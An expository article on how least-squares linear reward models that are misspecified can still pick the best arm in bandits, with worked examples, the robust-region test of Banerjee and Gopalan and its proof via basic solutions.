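# When a wrong reward model still leads to good decisions in bandits and Markov decision processes

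## Bandits, reward models and what it means for a model to be wrong

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions, or arms, and sees a reward only for the arm it chooses. Learning about each arm separately is slow when there are many, so agents often fit a reward model, a function with adjustable parameters that predicts an arm's reward from a description of the arm. Data on one arm then inform predictions for similar arms. But the function is usually too simple to match the true rewards, so some of its predictions stay wrong however long the agent plays.

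An agent that plays the arm with the highest predicted reward can pick the best arm even when every prediction is badly wrong. In *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) proved that two standard algorithms learn to play the best arm for every true reward vector in a set called the robust region, where the model's error can be arbitrarily large. In the version published at the AISTATS conference, Banerjee and Gopalan (2026) offer this as an explanation for why methods that use approximate values succeed in practice. Most theory in this field starts by assuming that the model is correct, and Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) point out in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* that existing bandit and reinforcement learning algorithms rely on this assumption.

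### Bandits, contexts and states

An invented example illustrates most of the definitions. A doctor gives each new patient one or two units of a drug. On average, one unit raises a patient's health score by 1 point, and two units lower it by 1 point. The doctor does not know these averages and sees only how the chosen dose changed that patient's score.

This is a bandit with two arms. We write μ_i for the mean reward of arm i, and here the mean rewards are +1 and −1. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) also uses a doctor as its running example, and stresses that the feedback is partial because an outcome under one treatment reveals nothing directly about the treatments the patient did not get. The agent's choices therefore determine what data it has.

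The *gap* of an arm is the mean reward of the best arm minus that arm's own. The two-unit dose has a gap of 2. *Regret* adds up the gaps of the arms that the agent actually played over T rounds:

Regret(T) = Σ_t (μ_best − μ_a(t)),

where a(t) is the arm played in round t. A doctor who gives two units to 10 patients out of 100 has a regret of 20, whatever luck those patients had. Regret is *sublinear* if Regret(T)/T goes to zero, that is, if the average loss per round vanishes. Regret that grows like √T qualifies: it amounts to about 0.01 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million, up to a constant factor. If the doctor goes on giving the wrong dose to a fixed share of patients, regret is linear, and no amount of experience brings the average loss down.

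Two extensions of the bandit come up later. In a *contextual bandit* the agent sees some information before each choice, such as the patient's age and medical history, and the best arm may differ from one patient to the next. What the agent needs is then a *policy*, a rule that maps each situation to an action ("one unit for adults, none for children"). In a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, the action also affects the next situation, now called a state. A doctor who treats the same patient over several visits faces an MDP, because today's dose changes the patient's condition at the next visit. An agent in an MDP has to look beyond the immediate reward R(s, a) of action a in state s, and the quantity it needs is the *Q-value*, the total reward expected from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards:

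Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + the expected value of max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state. Foster and Rakhlin locate the difference between the two settings in control: an agent in a contextual bandit takes the sequence of contexts as given, while one in an MDP tries to steer it.

### Fitting a model to the agent's own data

A *feature vector* φ_i is a list of d known numbers that describe arm i. In the doctor's problem, d is 1 and the only feature is the dose. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) uses features that describe the article and the reader, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The rows of the feature matrix Φ are the K feature vectors.

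A *linear reward model* predicts the reward of arm i as the inner product φ_i·θ, where θ is a vector of d parameters. The doctor's linear model predicts "dose times θ", so two units must have exactly twice the effect of one. *Least squares* picks the θ with the smallest sum of squared differences between predictions and observed rewards. (If one patient on one unit gained 3 points and another gained 1, least squares gives θ = 2.)

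It helps to group those squared differences by arm. Suppose the agent has played arm i in a share α_i of all rounds so far and has seen an average reward m_i from it. For each arm the squared differences add up to the number of plays times (φ_i·θ − m_i)², plus a term that does not contain θ. Dividing by the number of rounds turns the play counts into shares, and the estimate becomes

θ̂ = the θ that minimizes Σ_i α_i (φ_i·θ − m_i)² = (ΦᵀΛΦ)⁻¹ ΦᵀΛm,

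where Λ is the diagonal matrix with the shares α_i on its diagonal and m is the vector of average rewards. Banerjee and Gopalan work with the estimate in this form. (The inverse exists once the agent has played d arms with linearly independent features.)

This fit weights each arm by how often the agent has sampled it. If some θ matched every reward exactly, the weights would hardly matter, since with enough data that θ would bring every term in the sum close to zero at once. When no θ does, reducing some terms increases others, and the estimate favours the arms with the most data. The agent's choices therefore affect its estimate, which in turn affects its later choices.

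The two doses show how badly this can go. Let α be the share of patients who got one unit, and leave out noise. The formula gives

θ̂ = (α − 2(1 − α)) / (α + 4(1 − α)).

If 90% of patients got one unit, θ̂ is about 0.54. The model then predicts 0.54 for one unit and 1.08 for two, so a doctor who follows it switches to two units. If only half the patients got one unit, θ̂ is −0.2. The model then predicts that both doses are harmful but one unit is less so, and the doctor switches back. The estimate crosses zero at α = 2/3, and a doctor who always follows the model ends up keeping α near that value, giving a third of all patients the wrong dose forever. The average loss is 2/3 of a point per patient.

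### Realizability and the misspecification error

Rewards are *realizable* if some θ reproduces all of them, and *misspecified* if none does. The *misspecification error* ρ measures by how much the model class falls short:

ρ = min over θ of max over i of |φ_i·θ − μ_i|.

The quantity ρ is the largest error on any arm when θ is chosen to make that largest error as small as possible. For the doctor, θ = 0 leaves an error of 1 on each dose. A larger θ increases the error on two units and a smaller θ increases the error on one unit, so ρ = 1. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of worst-case measure for contextual bandits, taking the maximum over contexts as well as actions.

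ρ is defined at the best θ, which least squares may not find. When 90% of the data comes from the one-unit dose, the doctor's estimate for the other dose is off by about 2.08, more than twice ρ.

A prediction can be wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with ρ, and it is worth keeping these apart:

- **Too few data.** A doctor who has never given two units has no direct evidence about them. More trials of the neglected arm fix this.
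- **Noise.** Patients on the same dose respond differently, so the average over a handful of them can mislead. The error of an average over n plays shrinks roughly like 1/√n, which means that four times the data halve it.
- **A model class that cannot fit.** A straight line through the origin cannot pass through +1 at one unit and −1 at two.

Unlimited data removes every source of error in a reward model except the model class's inability to fit the true rewards. Hong and colleagues call a model class misspecified when its best predictor can still have an error "even with unlimited data and no statistical noise".

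Regret guarantees that allow for misspecification usually get worse as ρ grows. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) reviews earlier results, including an upper bound of order d√T + ρ√d·T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The last term is proportional to T, so for any fixed ρ above zero the bound allows a constant loss in every round. ρ alone does not determine whether a given agent suffers that loss.

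### Accurate values, correct ranking, correct top choice

Suppose three arms have true mean rewards of 10, 6 and 5, and a model predicts 3, 1 and 2. Every prediction is too low, by 3 to 7 points, and the model wrongly ranks the third arm above the second. But it still ranks the first arm highest, so an agent that plays the arm with the highest predicted reward also gets the highest true mean reward.

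Accurate predictions are a stronger requirement than a correct ranking, which is stronger than a correct top choice. If every prediction is off by less than half the smallest difference between two true rewards, the model ranks the arms correctly, and so it also puts the best arm first. But a model can rank every arm correctly despite large errors, and it can put the best arm first while misordering the others. A bandit agent with fixed arms needs only the correct top choice.

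Why, then, does so much theory go through accurate values? Because accuracy is sufficient and easy to work with. Let f be the true reward function, f̂ the estimate, b the best arm and g the arm with the highest estimate. Foster and Rakhlin split the loss from playing g as

f(b) − f(g) = [f(b) − f̂(b)] + [f̂(b) − f̂(g)] + [f̂(g) − f(g)].

The middle bracket is never positive, since g has the highest estimate, and the outer brackets are estimation errors. So the loss is at most twice the largest estimation error, and it goes to zero as that error does. For the three arms above, the largest error is 7, so the bound is 14, while the actual loss is 0. The bound holds but is loose because the best arm also has the highest estimate. That makes b and g the same arm, so the outer brackets, +7 and −7, cancel, while the bound adds their sizes.

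The same distinction matters whenever training maximizes a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the true reward. For example, developers may train a language model against a reward model fitted to human judgements. A proxy with inaccurate values can still lead to good behaviour, while one that is accurate on average can lead to bad behaviour if its errors affect which action ranks highest.

### Two algorithms: ε-greedy and LinUCB

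An agent that always plays the arm with the highest estimated reward can fail even without misspecification. In an example from Foster and Rakhlin, one arm always pays 1/2, and the other pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing. The agent tries each arm once, then always plays the one with the higher average reward so far. With probability 1/4, the better arm pays nothing on its only trial, so the agent never plays it again and loses an average of 1/4 per round from then on. This failure comes from having too little data, and the agent can avoid it by continuing to explore.

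*ε-greedy* explores at random. In each round t it does the following:

1. Compute the least-squares estimate θ̂ from all rewards so far.
2. With probability 1 − ε_t, play the arm with the highest prediction φ_i·θ̂. Otherwise play an arm drawn uniformly at random.
3. Observe the reward and add it to the data.

The exploration rate ε_t should fall over time, but slowly enough that the algorithm keeps trying every arm. Banerjee and Gopalan set it to 1/√t, which gives about 200 random rounds in the first 10,000.

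*LinUCB* explores where the data are thin. Li and colleagues gave the algorithm its name and tested it on recorded traffic from the Yahoo! front page, more than 33 million events, where it drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored context. Their simplest version keeps separate parameters for each article. With a single θ for all arms, which is the form that matters here (also known as OFUL), a round goes like this:

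1. Compute θ̂, and the matrix V that sums φφᵀ over the feature vectors of all past plays. (Most versions add an identity matrix so that V is invertible from the start.)
2. Give each arm the score φ_i·θ̂ + c·√(φ_iᵀV⁻¹φ_i), where c sets the level of confidence.
3. Play the arm with the highest score, observe the reward, and update.

The square root is large for an arm whose features point in a direction that past plays have barely covered, and it shrinks as data accumulate. The score is also the highest reward that arm i could have under any θ in the confidence set, an ellipsoid around θ̂. If rewards are realizable, this set contains the true θ with high probability. Each arm's score is then at least its true mean reward, and the loss in a round is no larger than the uncertainty about the arm played. The first step of this standard argument for LinUCB fails under misspecification, because there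 is no true θ for the set to contain.

Neither ε-greedy nor LinUCB exploration helps the doctor. Many patients already receive each dose, so ε-greedy's random trials don't supply any information the fit lacked, and as ε_t falls the split between doses still settles at two thirds and one third. LinUCB adds a bonus to each dose, but the bonus shrinks over time and the split tends to the same proportions.

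## Two arms and one feature: large errors with the right choice, small errors with the wrong one

The doctor's estimate changes sign with the data, and the dose changes whenever the sign does. Banerjee and Gopalan introduce their results with a bandit of the same size in which the estimate's sign can't change. Its two arms have features 3 and 1 and true mean rewards 20 and 3. For simplicity, there is no noise, so every play of an arm returns exactly its mean. The model predicts 3θ for arm 1 and θ for arm 2. Arm 1 requires θ = 20/3 and arm 2 requires θ = 3, so no θ fits both exactly.

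### An estimate confined to an interval

After n₁ plays of arm 1 and n₂ plays of arm 2, least squares gives

θ̂ = (3n₁μ₁ + n₂μ₂) / (9n₁ + n₂).

The same expression can be written as

θ̂ = w·(μ₁/3) + (1 − w)·μ₂, with w = 9n₁ / (9n₁ + n₂).

This is a weighted average of the θ that fits arm 1 and the θ that fits arm 2. The agent's choices affect only the weight w. A play of arm 1 counts nine times as much as a play of arm 2, because each play is weighted by the square of its arm's feature. One play of each arm gives θ̂ = 6.3. One play of arm 1 and 99 of arm 2 give about 3.3, and the model predicts 9.9 for arm 1 and 3.3 for arm 2.

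The average stays between 3 and 20/3 no matter how lopsided the data are, so it is positive and 3θ̂ is larger than θ̂. An agent that follows the model therefore plays arm 1 in every round and has no further regret.

For these two features, the misspecification error is ρ = |μ₁ − 3μ₂|/4, which is 2.75 here, while the gap is 17. A correct choice is perhaps unsurprising when the error is so much smaller than the gap, but Banerjee and Gopalan also consider true rewards of 20 and 18, where ρ is 8.5 and the gap is only 2. The estimate then lies between 20/3 and 18, so it is still positive and the model always ranks arm 1 first.

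The predictions themselves are poor. If nearly all the data come from arm 2, the model predicts about 54 for arm 1, whose true reward is 20. An agent that follows the model ends up playing only arm 1. Its prediction for arm 1 then approaches the correct 20, while its prediction for arm 2 approaches 6.7, which is more than 11 points too low. The agent never collects the data that would correct this error, but it loses no reward because arm 1 is better. The agent still chooses correctly with rewards of 20 and 19.99, where ρ is almost 10 and the gap is 0.01.

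### Smaller errors, worse choices

With the same features but true rewards of 3 and 4, arm 2 is now the better arm. The estimate lies between 1 and 4 whatever the agent has played, so it is positive and the model always ranks arm 1 first. More data on arm 2 do not help, because a thousand plays of it would bring θ̂ close to 4, and the model would then predict about 12 for arm 1. The agent loses 1 point in every round, even though ρ is 2.25, less than in either of the two successful cases.

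With rewards of 2 and −1 the outcome depends on the data. Here ρ is 1.25 and the gap is 3. Since ρ is less than half the gap, some θ must rank the arms correctly, and θ = 0.25 is one: it predicts 0.75 and 0.25. Least squares need not find it, though. The estimate is

θ̂ = (6n₁ − n₂) / (9n₁ + n₂),

which is positive only if 6n₁ is greater than n₂, that is, if more than a seventh of the plays so far were of arm 1.

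| True rewards | θ̂ lies between | ρ | Gap | ρ ÷ gap | Model's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | −1 and 0.67 | 1.25 | 3 | 0.42 | depends on the data |
| (3, 4) | 1 and 4 | 2.25 | 1 | 2.25 | always wrong |
| (20, 3) | 3 and 6.67 | 2.75 | 17 | 0.16 | always right |
| (20, 18) | 6.67 and 18 | 8.5 | 2 | 4.25 | always right |

The two cases with the smallest ρ are the two that can fail. Dividing ρ by the gap doesn't separate success from failure either, because the successful cases include both the lowest and the highest ratio. The sign of θ̂ determines the outcome, since 3θ̂ exceeds θ̂ exactly when θ̂ is positive, and neither ρ nor the gap determines that sign.

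### A wrong choice that confirms itself

Suppose an agent facing rewards of 2 and −1 starts with one play of arm 1 and seven of arm 2, perhaps because it inherits records from someone who preferred arm 2. Then θ̂ = −1/16, and the model predicts −0.19 for arm 1 and −0.06 for arm 2, so the agent plays arm 2. That play lowers θ̂ to −2/17, and the agent keeps choosing arm 2. The estimate approaches −1, where the model predicts the reward of arm 2 exactly but predicts −3 for arm 1. The prediction error for arm 2 shrinks with each play, while the agent forever earns 3 points less per round than it would from arm 1.

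This requires the initial plays to be split unevenly between the arms. If the agent starts by playing each arm once, θ̂ is 0.5, and the same mechanism keeps it on arm 1 permanently.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, call a model like θ = −1 a *decoy* because it matches the true reward of an inferior arm and ranks that arm first. Their theorem concerns a greedy agent, which always plays the arm its fitted model ranks first, when rewards are noisy and the candidate models form a finite set that includes the true one. If the set contains a decoy, an agent that starts with one sample of each arm has a positive probability of playing the inferior arm in every later round. If there is no decoy, regret grows only logarithmically.

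The probability of getting stuck may be very small in that setting, because noise in the first samples has to point to the wrong model. With a misspecified model, the agent can get stuck without any noise. The agent above has seen the exact reward of both arms and could identify the better one from a table of averages, 2 for arm 1 and −1 for arm 2. It picks the worse arm because it chooses by the fitted model, where seven plays of arm 2 outweigh one of arm 1.

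Exploration helps mainly when it comes early. Under ε-greedy, while the model ranks arm 2 first, the agent plays arm 1 with probability ε_t/2. Each play of arm 1 adds 6 to the numerator of θ̂ and each play of arm 2 subtracts 1, so the numerator rises on average only if that probability exceeds 1/7. With ε_t = 1/√t, this holds up to round 12. A lucky run of random trials can still make the agent switch to arm 1 later, but the longer it has played arm 2, the longer the run has to be.

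LinUCB has a different weakness. With a single feature, its bonuses are 3c/√(9n₁ + n₂) for arm 1 and c/√(9n₁ + n₂) for arm 2, so playing arm 2 also shrinks the bonus of the neglected arm 1. If c stays at 1, LinUCB recovers after starting with one play of arm 1 and seven of arm 2, but not after one and eleven.

The signs of the two rewards, together with their order, give a complete list of what can happen to a greedy agent with these features when there is no noise:

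- **Always right.** Either μ₁ > μ₂ > 0 or μ₁ < μ₂ < 0. This is the robust region, where the model ranks the best arm first under every sampling distribution.
- **Always wrong.** The rewards have the same sign but the opposite order, as in (3, 4).
- **Dependent on the start.** μ₁ is positive and μ₂ negative, as in (2, −1). Whichever arm the agent favours, further plays of it strengthen the preference.
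- **Never settled.** μ₁ is negative and μ₂ positive. Data on arm 1 push θ̂ down until the agent switches to arm 2, and data on arm 2 push it back up. The doctor has this problem, with the two-unit dose as the arm with the larger feature.

If we plot the possible reward pairs as points in a plane, each of these outcomes covers a quarter of it. The robust region is therefore fairly large, but most reward pairs lie outside it.

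Dai and colleagues find a similar division for Thompson sampling, which draws a model at random from its current beliefs and plays that model's best arm. In a misspecified bandit with two arms and Gaussian rewards, the beliefs concentrate on the correct model, concentrate on an incorrect one, or remain mixed indefinitely.

### The zero point of the reward

Adding the same number to every reward leaves the gaps and the regret of any sequence of plays unchanged, but it can change which arm the agent chooses if its linear model has no constant term. For example, adding 2 to both rewards in the case (2, −1) gives 4 and 1. The estimate then lies between 1 and 4/3, so the agent plays arm 1 after any start, including one play of arm 1 and seven of arm 2.

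This shift works because it makes both rewards positive, not because it lowers ρ from 1.25 to 0.25. Adding 20 instead gives rewards of 22 and 19, which are also both positive, and the model still always ranks arm 1 first even though ρ rises to 8.75.

Shifting both rewards by a constant can also make the agent settle on the wrong arm. Subtracting 5 from each reward in the comfortable case (20, 3) gives 15 and −2, and an agent with enough early data on arm 2 then gets stuck on it. Subtracting 25 gives −5 and −22. Every possible θ̂ is then negative, so the agent plays arm 2 in every round and earns 17 points less each time than it would from arm 1. Recording the same outcomes as shortfalls from a target of 25, rather than as scores above zero, is equivalent to subtracting 25.

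This happens because the model has no *intercept*, a parameter b added to every prediction. Its predictions are 3θ and θ, so it must predict zero for any arm whose feature is zero. With an intercept, the predictions are 3θ + b and θ + b. Shifting all rewards by a constant then changes only the least-squares value of b, so the ranking stays the same. With two arms, the intercept also removes the misspecification, because two parameters can match two rewards. With more arms, the model may still be wrong, but such a shift still doesn't change its ranking.

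Shifting the rewards cannot replace an intercept, because choosing the direction of the shift requires already knowing the best arm. A large enough positive shift makes the agent choose arm 1 whichever arm is better. This fixes (2, −1), but (3, 4) needs a negative shift. Subtracting 5 gives (−2, −1), and the model then always ranks arm 2 first, correctly.

The agent succeeds with rewards (20, 18) only because the features happen to favour the better arm. It would choose arm 1 just as firmly if the rewards were 18 and 20. In a model with one feature, the data affect the choice only through the sign of θ̂, so when both rewards are positive, the features determine the ranking before the first play.

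### Many arms, one positive feature each

The weighted average extends to any number of arms. If arm i has a positive feature φ_i and makes up a share α_i of the plays, then

θ̂ = Σ_i w_i (μ_i/φ_i), with w_i proportional to α_i φ_i².

The arm with the largest feature ranks first if θ̂ is positive, and the arm with the smallest feature ranks first if θ̂ is negative, so an arm in between can never rank first.

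The best arm comes first under every sampling distribution in exactly two situations:

1. It has the largest feature, and all rewards are positive.
2. It has the smallest feature, and all rewards are negative.

These conditions are sufficient because an average of numbers with the same sign has that sign. They are also necessary, because if the best arm has the largest feature but some other arm has a negative reward, an agent whose data come almost entirely from that other arm gets a negative θ̂. Banerjee and Gopalan's general theorem covers any number of features and reduces to this rule when there is only one.

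The rule permits very large errors. If three arms have features 1, 2 and 3 and rewards 99, 1 and 100, then ρ is about 66 and the gap is 1, but the model still ranks the third arm first whatever the data. If the rewards are instead 5, 9 and 1, as might happen with a drug that works best at a medium dose, the model always ranks the highest dose first because all the rewards are positive, even though that dose is the worst of the three.

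An intercept would not give the medium dose the highest prediction, because a straight line reaches its highest point at one end. Adding the square of the dose as a second feature could. Adding a ridge penalty λθ² does not help either. Practitioners often use this penalty to keep estimates small, and Banerjee and Gopalan also analyse it. With one feature, it adds a positive number to the denominator of θ̂ and leaves the numerator unchanged, so all predictions shrink by the same factor and their order stays the same.

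More features do not guarantee that every arm can come first. In one of Banerjee and Gopalan's experiments, three arms have the feature vectors (2, 3), (4, 5) and (6, 7). The middle vector is the average of the other two, so for every θ the middle arm's prediction is the average of the other two predictions and can never be higher than both.

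## Three arms and two features: a test that covers every sampling pattern

With one feature, data can change the model's first choice only by changing the sign of θ̂. With two features, θ̂ is a point in a plane, and different data can move it in many directions. An agent can divide its plays among the arms in infinitely many ways, but Banerjee and Gopalan found a finite test that covers all of these divisions. The test is to fit the model exactly to every possible set of d arms and check that each fit ranks the best arm first.

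Their example has three arms with feature vectors (2, 3), (4, 5) and (2, 1). Writing p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the predictions, we get

p₁ = 2θ₁ + 3θ₂, p₂ = 4θ₁ + 5θ₂, p₃ = 2θ₁ + θ₂.

The model's predictions satisfy 3p₁ − 2p₂ + p₃ = 0 for every θ. The model can therefore match the rewards of any two arms exactly, but those two rewards then determine its prediction for the third.

### The parameters that rank an arm first

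Let Θ_k be the set of parameter vectors that rank arm k strictly first:

Θ_k = {θ : φ_k·θ > φ_i·θ for every other arm i}.

Here arm 2 beats arm 1 when θ₁ + θ₂ is positive, and it beats arm 3 when θ₁ + 2θ₂ is positive. The set Θ_2 is the wedge of the plane where both sums are positive. The sets for arms 1 and 3 are also wedges, and the three together fill the plane except for their borders, where two arms tie.

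The set Θ_k of parameter vectors that rank arm k first is convex, because any weighted average of two such vectors also satisfies every inequality φ_k·θ > φ_i·θ.

A reward vector μ is in the robust region for arm k, written C_k, if k is its best arm and its noiseless least-squares fit lies in Θ_k under every sampling distribution that makes the fit unique.

### Every fit is an average of basic solutions

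The parameter vectors that fit arm 1 exactly form a line in the plane, 2θ₁ + 3θ₂ = μ₁, and arms 2 and 3 each give a line too. A basic solution is a point where two of these lines cross. We write θ₁₂ for the solution that fits arms 1 and 2, and define θ₁₃ and θ₂₃ similarly. Unless the rewards are realizable, these three points are the corners of a triangle, and the least-squares estimate always lies in it.

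The general statement holds for any number of arms and features. For a set J of d arms, let Φ_J be the matrix of their features and θ_J the basic solution that fits them. Then

θ̂ = Σ_J w_J θ_J, with w_J proportional to det(Φ_J)² times the product of the shares α_i of the arms in J.

The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. With a single feature, each J contains one arm i, det(Φ_J) is φ_i, and the formula becomes the weighted average of the ratios μ_i/φ_i from the previous section.

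Banerjee and Gopalan take this lemma from a 1996 paper by Anders Forsgren. Forsgren and Sporre (2001), in *On Weighted Linear Least-Squares Problems Related to Interior Methods*, credit the formula to Dikin, who used it to analyse an algorithm for linear programming. Forsgren extended the formula in 1996 to weight matrices that are not diagonal, but the bandit problem doesn't need this extension.

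The proof rests on two standard facts about determinants. The estimate solves (ΦᵀΛΦ)θ̂ = ΦᵀΛμ.

1. Cramer's rule gives the r-th component of θ̂ as det(ΦᵀΛΨ) / det(ΦᵀΛΦ), where Ψ is Φ with its r-th column replaced by μ.
2. The Cauchy–Binet formula expands each of these determinants into a sum over all sets J of d arms. The term for J is the product of its shares times det(Φ_J)·det(Ψ_J) in the numerator, and the same product times det(Φ_J)² in the denominator.
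3. Cramer's rule for the d equations in J alone says that det(Ψ_J) equals det(Φ_J) times the r-th component of θ_J. Substituting this into the numerator gives the lemma. Sets with det(Φ_J) = 0 drop out.

For the three arms above, the determinants are −2, −4 and −6. Squaring them and dividing by 4 gives 1, 4 and 9, so the weights of θ₁₂, θ₁₃ and θ₂₃ are proportional to α₁α₂, 4α₁α₃ and 9α₂α₃. The absolute value of a determinant is the area that two feature vectors span, so a pair of arms with nearly parallel features gets little weight. *Exact Recovery Thresholds for Weighted Data Selection in Vector-Valued Linear Regression* (2026) uses the same two-feature weights in its work on choosing small training sets.

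The weights also work as probabilities. If we have equal data on every arm, draw a set J of d arms with probability w_J, and fit only those arms, the result on average equals the fit to all the arms. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) describes this procedure, called volume-squared sampling, as a way to solve least-squares problems from a few of their rows.

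### The test and its proof

A reward vector whose best arm is k lies in the robust region exactly when every basic solution lies in Θ_k (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024 version, Theorem 2.9).

Suppose every basic solution ranks arm k first. Any least-squares fit is a weighted average of basic solutions, and Θ_k is convex, so the fit also ranks arm k first.

Suppose that some θ_J does not rank arm k first. An agent that has played only the d arms in J can match their rewards exactly with d parameters, so its fit is θ_J, and arm k does not come first under that sampling distribution. The same failure can usually occur even if the agent sometimes plays the other arms. If θ_J ranks another arm strictly first, a small enough share of data from the arms outside J changes the fit too little to alter which arm comes first.

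With three arms, sampling distributions can produce every point inside the triangle. The weight of each basic solution is proportional to its squared determinant divided by the share of the arm it leaves out, so we can choose shares that give any positive weights. *Exact Risk Ratios for Weighted Data Selection in Linear Regression* (Zhang, 2026) proves this for any d + 1 data points in d dimensions.

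### Two reward vectors

Take rewards of (10, 11, 9) and (3, 11, 8). Arm 2 is the best arm in both.

| Rewards | Arms fitted | θ | Predictions for arms 1, 2, 3 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 11, 9) | 1 and 2 | (−8.5, 9) | 10, 11, −8 | arm 2 |
| (10, 11, 9) | 1 and 3 | (4.25, 0.5) | 10, 19.5, 9 | arm 2 |
| (10, 11, 9) | 2 and 3 | (5.67, −2.33) | 4.33, 11, 9 | arm 2 |
| (3, 11, 8) | 1 and 2 | (9, −5) | 3, 11, 13 | arm 3 |
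| (3, 11, 8) | 1 and 3 | (5.25, −2.5) | 3, 8.5, 8 | arm 2 |
| (3, 11, 8) | 2 and 3 | (4.83, −1.67) | 4.67, 11, 8 | arm 2 |

The rewards (10, 11, 9) pass the test, so the model ranks arm 2 first however the plays are divided among the arms. Its predictions can still be far off. A model fitted only to arms 1 and 2 mispredicts arm 3 by 17 points. With equal data from all three arms, the predictions are about 6.4, 13.4 and 7.8, which wrongly puts arm 3 above arm 1.

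The model's predictions always satisfy 3p₁ − 2p₂ + p₃ = 0, but the true rewards give 30 − 22 + 9 = 17. If every prediction is within ρ of the true reward, the errors can change this expression by at most 6ρ, so ρ must be at least 17/6. This bound is attainable, so the misspecification error is 17/6, or about 2.83. The smallest gap is 1.

The problem (3, 11, 8) fails the test, even though it looks like the easier problem by both measures. The same calculation gives ρ = 5/6, and the smallest gap is 3. It fails because, by the identity, a model that matches arms 1 and 2 must predict 2·11 − 3·3 = 13 for arm 3.

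### The shape of the robust region

Every condition in the test is a linear inequality in the rewards. For arm 2 in this example, the full list reduces to

μ₁ < μ₂ < 3μ₁ and −μ₁ < μ₃ < μ₂.

The region is defined by finitely many strict inequalities, so rewards inside it stay there after any small enough change, which will matter once rewards are noisy. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also preserves the inequalities, so ρ has no upper limit within the region. ρ can also be large relative to the gap. For example, with rewards of (10, 10.01, 9), it is more than 300 times the smallest gap.

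The condition μ₂ < 3μ₁ fails if the best arm's reward is too high. Raising that reward from 11 to 31 in the first example gives (10, 31, 9), and the fit to arms 1 and 2 then predicts 32 for arm 3 and ranks it first. A larger gap therefore doesn't always put an instance deeper inside the robust region, although Banerjee and Gopalan remark that it does when discussing their two-arm figure.

To measure how much of the space the region covers, suppose we draw the three rewards independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Then 5 draws in 18, or about 28%, are robust. The inequalities hold in two thirds of the draws where arm 2 is best and in one sixth of those where arm 3 is best. They never hold where arm 1 is best, because the fit to arms 1 and 3 predicts a higher reward for arm 2 than for arm 1 whenever μ₁ + μ₃ is positive.

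The zero point of the reward still matters because this model has no intercept. Adding 2 to every reward turns (3, 11, 8) into (5, 13, 10), which passes the test.

A ridge penalty can change the ranking when there are two features, though not when there is one. Banerjee and Gopalan treat the penalty as d imaginary arms with reward zero, one for each parameter, which adds basic solutions with some parameters equal to zero to the test. The rewards (10, 11, 9) pass both the ordinary test and this longer one, but (10, 11, −5) pass only the ordinary one. Suppose a greedy agent with a ridge penalty plays arm 3 first and sees −5. Its estimate is then a negative multiple of (2, 1), so arm 2 has the lowest prediction and arm 3 the highest. The agent keeps playing arm 3 and loses 16 points per round compared with arm 2. Without the penalty, it would have had to try a second arm before it could compute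 a fit.

### Learning outside the robust region

An agent facing (3, 11, 8) can still learn to play arm 2. Only θ₁₂ leads to the wrong choice, because it overestimates the reward of arm 3, the one arm it leaves out. An agent that acts on this estimate plays arm 3 and so collects the data that correct it.

We can work out how much data that takes. Arm 2's prediction minus arm 3's is −2 under θ₁₂, 0.5 under θ₁₃ and 3 under θ₂₃. Weighting these by the lemma, with play counts n₁, n₂ and n₃, shows that the model ranks arm 2 above arm 3 when

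n₃(2n₁ + 27n₂) > 2n₁n₂.

Arm 1 never ranks first, because all three basic solutions put arm 2 above it. If more than about 4.4% of the data comes from arm 3, the model ranks arm 2 first, however the agent divided the rest between arms 1 and 2.

Suppose a greedy agent starts with data from 1,000 plays of arm 1, 1,000 of arm 2 and none of arm 3. It plays arm 3 for 69 rounds and then switches to arm 2. As data on arm 2 accumulate, the inequality fails six more times, and each time the agent returns to arm 3 for one round. After 75 plays of arm 3, the inequality holds for every n₂, so the agent stays with arm 2 and its total regret stays at 225.

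The correction does not always happen. If arm 1's reward is 1 instead of 3, the rewards are (1, 11, 8), and θ₁₃ also ranks arm 3 first. A greedy agent that starts with three plays of arm 1 and one each of arms 2 and 3 then plays arm 3 forever and gets 3 points less per round than it would from arm 2. Its predictions approach 7.86 for arm 2 and 8 for arm 3. The gap is so small that, after a few rounds, one extra play of arm 2 would reverse the ranking, but the agent never makes that play because it always follows the model.

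The test is therefore sufficient for learning but not necessary. When rewards fail it, some sampling distribution makes the model rank a wrong arm first, but the agent's own choices may not produce that distribution.

### Arms that no parameters can rank first

For some arms, Θ_k is empty, so the robust region is empty too. One example is the middle arm in the previous section's problem with features (2, 3), (4, 5) and (6, 7). If that arm is the best, the model will never rank it first, even with unlimited exploration.

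In general, some θ ranks arm k strictly first exactly when φ_k is a corner of the *convex hull* of the feature vectors (the set of all their weighted averages) and no other arm has the same features. If φ_k is a weighted average of other arms' features, its prediction is the same weighted average of their predictions, so it cannot exceed all of them. Otherwise, a plane separates φ_k from the hull of the others, and some θ perpendicular to that plane ranks arm k first. For example, the points (2, 3), (4, 5) and (6, 7) lie on a line, so the middle one is not a corner and its arm cannot come strictly first. The points (2, 3), (4, 5) and (2, 1) form a triangle, so each arm can come first.

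Every arm that can come first also has a robust region. If the true rewards equal the predictions of any θ in Θ_k, all basic solutions equal θ and the test succeeds. It also succeeds for slightly different rewards that the model cannot match. But the region may lie far from the rewards that occur in practice. In the triangle example, arm 1 is a corner, yet it has no robust instances with positive rewards.

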